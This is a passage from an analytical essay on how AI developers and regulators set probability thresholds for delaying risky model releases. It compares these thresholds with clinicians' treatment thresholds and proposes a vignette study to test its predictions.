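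There is also reason to expect the opposite. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies set capability thresholds mostly by whether a model could cause great harm, and less by how likely that harm is. This can make the thresholds too strict, because criminals may never get access to the model or society may improve its defences.

### How far does the analogy hold?

A doctor sees many patients and learns what happened to some of them, while a developer makes only a few major release decisions a year. If a developer releases ten models, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is. A developer with too high a threshold could go years without learning of its mistake. Experience will do little to correct developers' thresholds, which strengthens the predictions that those thresholds will differ and won't fit stated harms. But a developer has weeks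 to do arithmetic that a doctor has to skip, which makes contradictions easier to avoid.

Regulators have even less experience with such decisions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that a government would restrict an AI system's release by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this didn't meet the forecast's criterion because Anthropic had already released the models.

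Committees make most of these decisions for AI, and their thresholds should vary less than individuals' do. If individual thresholds have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the averages of committees of nine should have a standard deviation of only 4, if the members think independently. That weakens the prediction of wide disagreement. But colleagues who chose the same employer and have the same boss don't think independently, so companies' thresholds could still differ widely. Jacobs and colleagues warn that power imbalances can discourage criticism, and that a facilitator can influence the result by spending more time on one kind of harm.

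They also noticed that participants could give a harm more weight after hearing about a real patient, and might undervalue more abstract harms such as transmission. Similarly, a company's committee might agree that a catastrophe caused by AI is 999 times as bad as losing a customer to a competitor, yet give the lost customer more weight when deciding, because everyone can picture that loss and nobody has seen such a catastrophe. This would strengthen the prediction that decisions won't match the harms people state.

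Competition could push developers towards similar thresholds, since none of them wants to be the only one to delay, but could leave those thresholds far from the regulators'. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts only the risk it adds to what it expects from its competitors' models, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

Developers also measure added risk from different starting points. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers using human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models as baselines. Suppose a company allows each new model to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk from the previous one. Ten models that each add 0.4 points would all pass, though together they add 4 points. A company that applied the same limit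 to the total risk added since a world without AI would stop after the first model. So developers with the same stated threshold could restrict models at very different levels of danger.

Doctors who treat tuberculosis can look up how often it kills, but there are no comparable figures for an AI catastrophe. This makes the prediction about better estimates less secure, because estimates have more room to improve. It also makes contradictions harder to prove. If a company's decision doesn't fit its stated view of the harms, the company can say it has revised that view, and there are no mortality figures to check the revision against.

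Finally, a patient bears most of the harm from either kind of error a doctor can make. With AI, the developer pays for a needless delay, but the public bears most of the harm from a dangerous release. The developer may rate the two errors honestly on society's behalf, then decide based on what it stands to lose itself.

The people who would bear the risk seem less willing to accept it. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 80% of whom would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This implies that they consider a catastrophe at least 1/0.045, or about 22, times as bad as the delay. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, which implies that they consider a catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as going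 without both. Respondents did not have to give anything up to support a delay, so people might accept more risk if a delay meant losing a medicine or a job.

AI developers don't necessarily ask the public what level of risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one company, evidently OpenAI, had consulted the public or regulators about this, and scored its framework 0% on that criterion.

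### Should developers publish a threshold?

If a developer published the probability at which it restricts models, outsiders could check its decisions against that number and dispute the number itself. Because NICE published its range, researchers could show that it often approved treatments more expensive than the range allowed, and companies and patients' groups could argue about the range. A promise of low risk, as in OpenAI's or Anthropic's policy, is much harder to check or dispute.

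Koessler and colleagues make a similar case for risk thresholds. Once a company has estimated a risk, it has strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable, which is harder to do if it has already set a limit. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also help a company treat biological and cyber risks consistently, although they note that estimates alone could achieve this.

The main objection is false precision, since estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues attribute this partly to there being few past incidents and to poor understanding of how AI systems fail. Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with great uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. If a company can't tell a 0.5% risk from a 5% risk, a published threshold of 1% won't help it much. But keeping the threshold private doesn't solve this. As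 Koessler and colleagues point out, companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

A company could also game its threshold by producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors estimate each step of a disaster, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no single person controls the result. This helps only if the assessors don't all underestimate the risk. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If every assessor says 40% instead, the estimate falls to about 1%. Regulators could check the estimates, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to the survey of national security practitioners, the US government can't verify the leading AI companies' claims.

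Legal exposure may worry companies more. If a developer published a risk threshold of 1% and then released a model whose risk its own staff had estimated at 2%, anyone the model harmed could use both numbers in court. To avoid this, the developer might publish a very high threshold or never write down an estimate. A law that required estimates and gave some protection to companies that made them honestly could reduce this problem.

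A company might also rely on a fixed threshold instead of good judgment. It might release a model because the estimated risk, 0.9%, is below the threshold, despite an alarming test result that the estimate didn't capture. To avoid this, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that crosses a risk threshold could be required only to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

Most of these objections apply more strongly to an automatic rule than to a published number. A company could publish its threshold, depart from it when it had good reason, and explain why. The exception is legal exposure, which a company could still face for departing from its threshold even if it explained why.

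A published threshold would also need a clear scope. A company that accepts a 1% chance that each model is dangerous, and releases 12 models a year, accepts about an 11% chance that at least one of them is dangerous, if the risks are independent. US rocket regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, or about 90 in a million in total, and now allow 100 in a million for all three together.

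### A study that could test the predictions

Researchers could test all five predictions with about 200 people from AI companies, regulators and organisations that evaluate models. Recruiting them would be difficult but possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of AI experts, had 163 participants out of 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, or about 20%. At that rate, 200 participants would require about 1,000 invitations. A collaborator on the survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* says in the report that the survey reached many serving US officials, who are usually hard to recruit.

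Each participant would read 30 vignettes, each about a new model, and decide whether to release the model or delay it for six months. Each vignette would give the probability that the model is dangerous, chosen at random from 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. It would also define "dangerous", for example as causing at least $100 billion in damage if released, so that participants didn't picture different disasters.

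The danger should be fictitious, so that employees can't just recite their company's policy. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) similarly asked British doctors about an invented disease called Green syndrome.

Participants would also say how many needless six-month delays would be as bad as one dangerous release. They could answer with any number, which avoids the ceiling that a ten-point scale put on the tuberculosis clinicians' ratings. Half would answer before the vignettes and half afterwards, in case one task influenced the other. All participants would list any downsides of delay they had counted, including any that depended on what they expected rivals to do.

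The researchers could then fit a curve to each person's decisions:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b · ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the stated probability of danger and P is the chance that the participant delays the model. The odds p/(1 − p) work better than the plain probability because the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters as much here as the difference between 1% and 10%. At the inferred threshold, where P is 50%, the decisions imply that a dangerous release is

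(1 − p)/p = e^(a/b)

times as bad as a needless delay. For the invented developer, this would be 19, and the researchers could compare it directly with the stated 999. The spread of inferred thresholds across participants would test the prediction about disagreement.

Two weeks later, participants would see ten of the vignettes again, with the names changed. In the clinical studies, a doctor who reversed her decision might have changed either her threshold or her reading of the case. These vignettes state the probability, so a reversal would more likely come from a changed threshold, unless the participant ignored the stated figure. The reversals would also show how much of the gap between 19 and 999 could be random error.

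Other vignettes could describe test results without giving a probability. Participants would write down their own estimate and decide, then receive an expert panel's estimate and decide again. If better estimates aligned decisions, disagreement should almost disappear the second time. To test the effect of wording, the researchers would randomly assign participants to read either that testers "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous or that they "have not shown" that it is. They could also tell half the participants that a rival was about to release a similar model, which would show how much competition moves the threshold.

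Finally, the participants would join 20 randomly formed groups of ten, discuss the two errors, and answer again both as individuals and as a group. The groups' averages should differ a little by chance before the discussion. If individual ratios typically differ from the overall average by a factor of 5, the groups' averages should typically differ from it by a factor of about 1.7. Larger differences after the discussion would suggest that the discussions had made the groups diverge.

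Even in a well-run study, participants would lose nothing by delaying an imaginary model. Developers could provide better evidence by recording, before each real decision, how probable they think the danger is, and sealing the record for a few years. A dozen such records could bracket a company's threshold, as Eisenberg and Hershey did for doctors.
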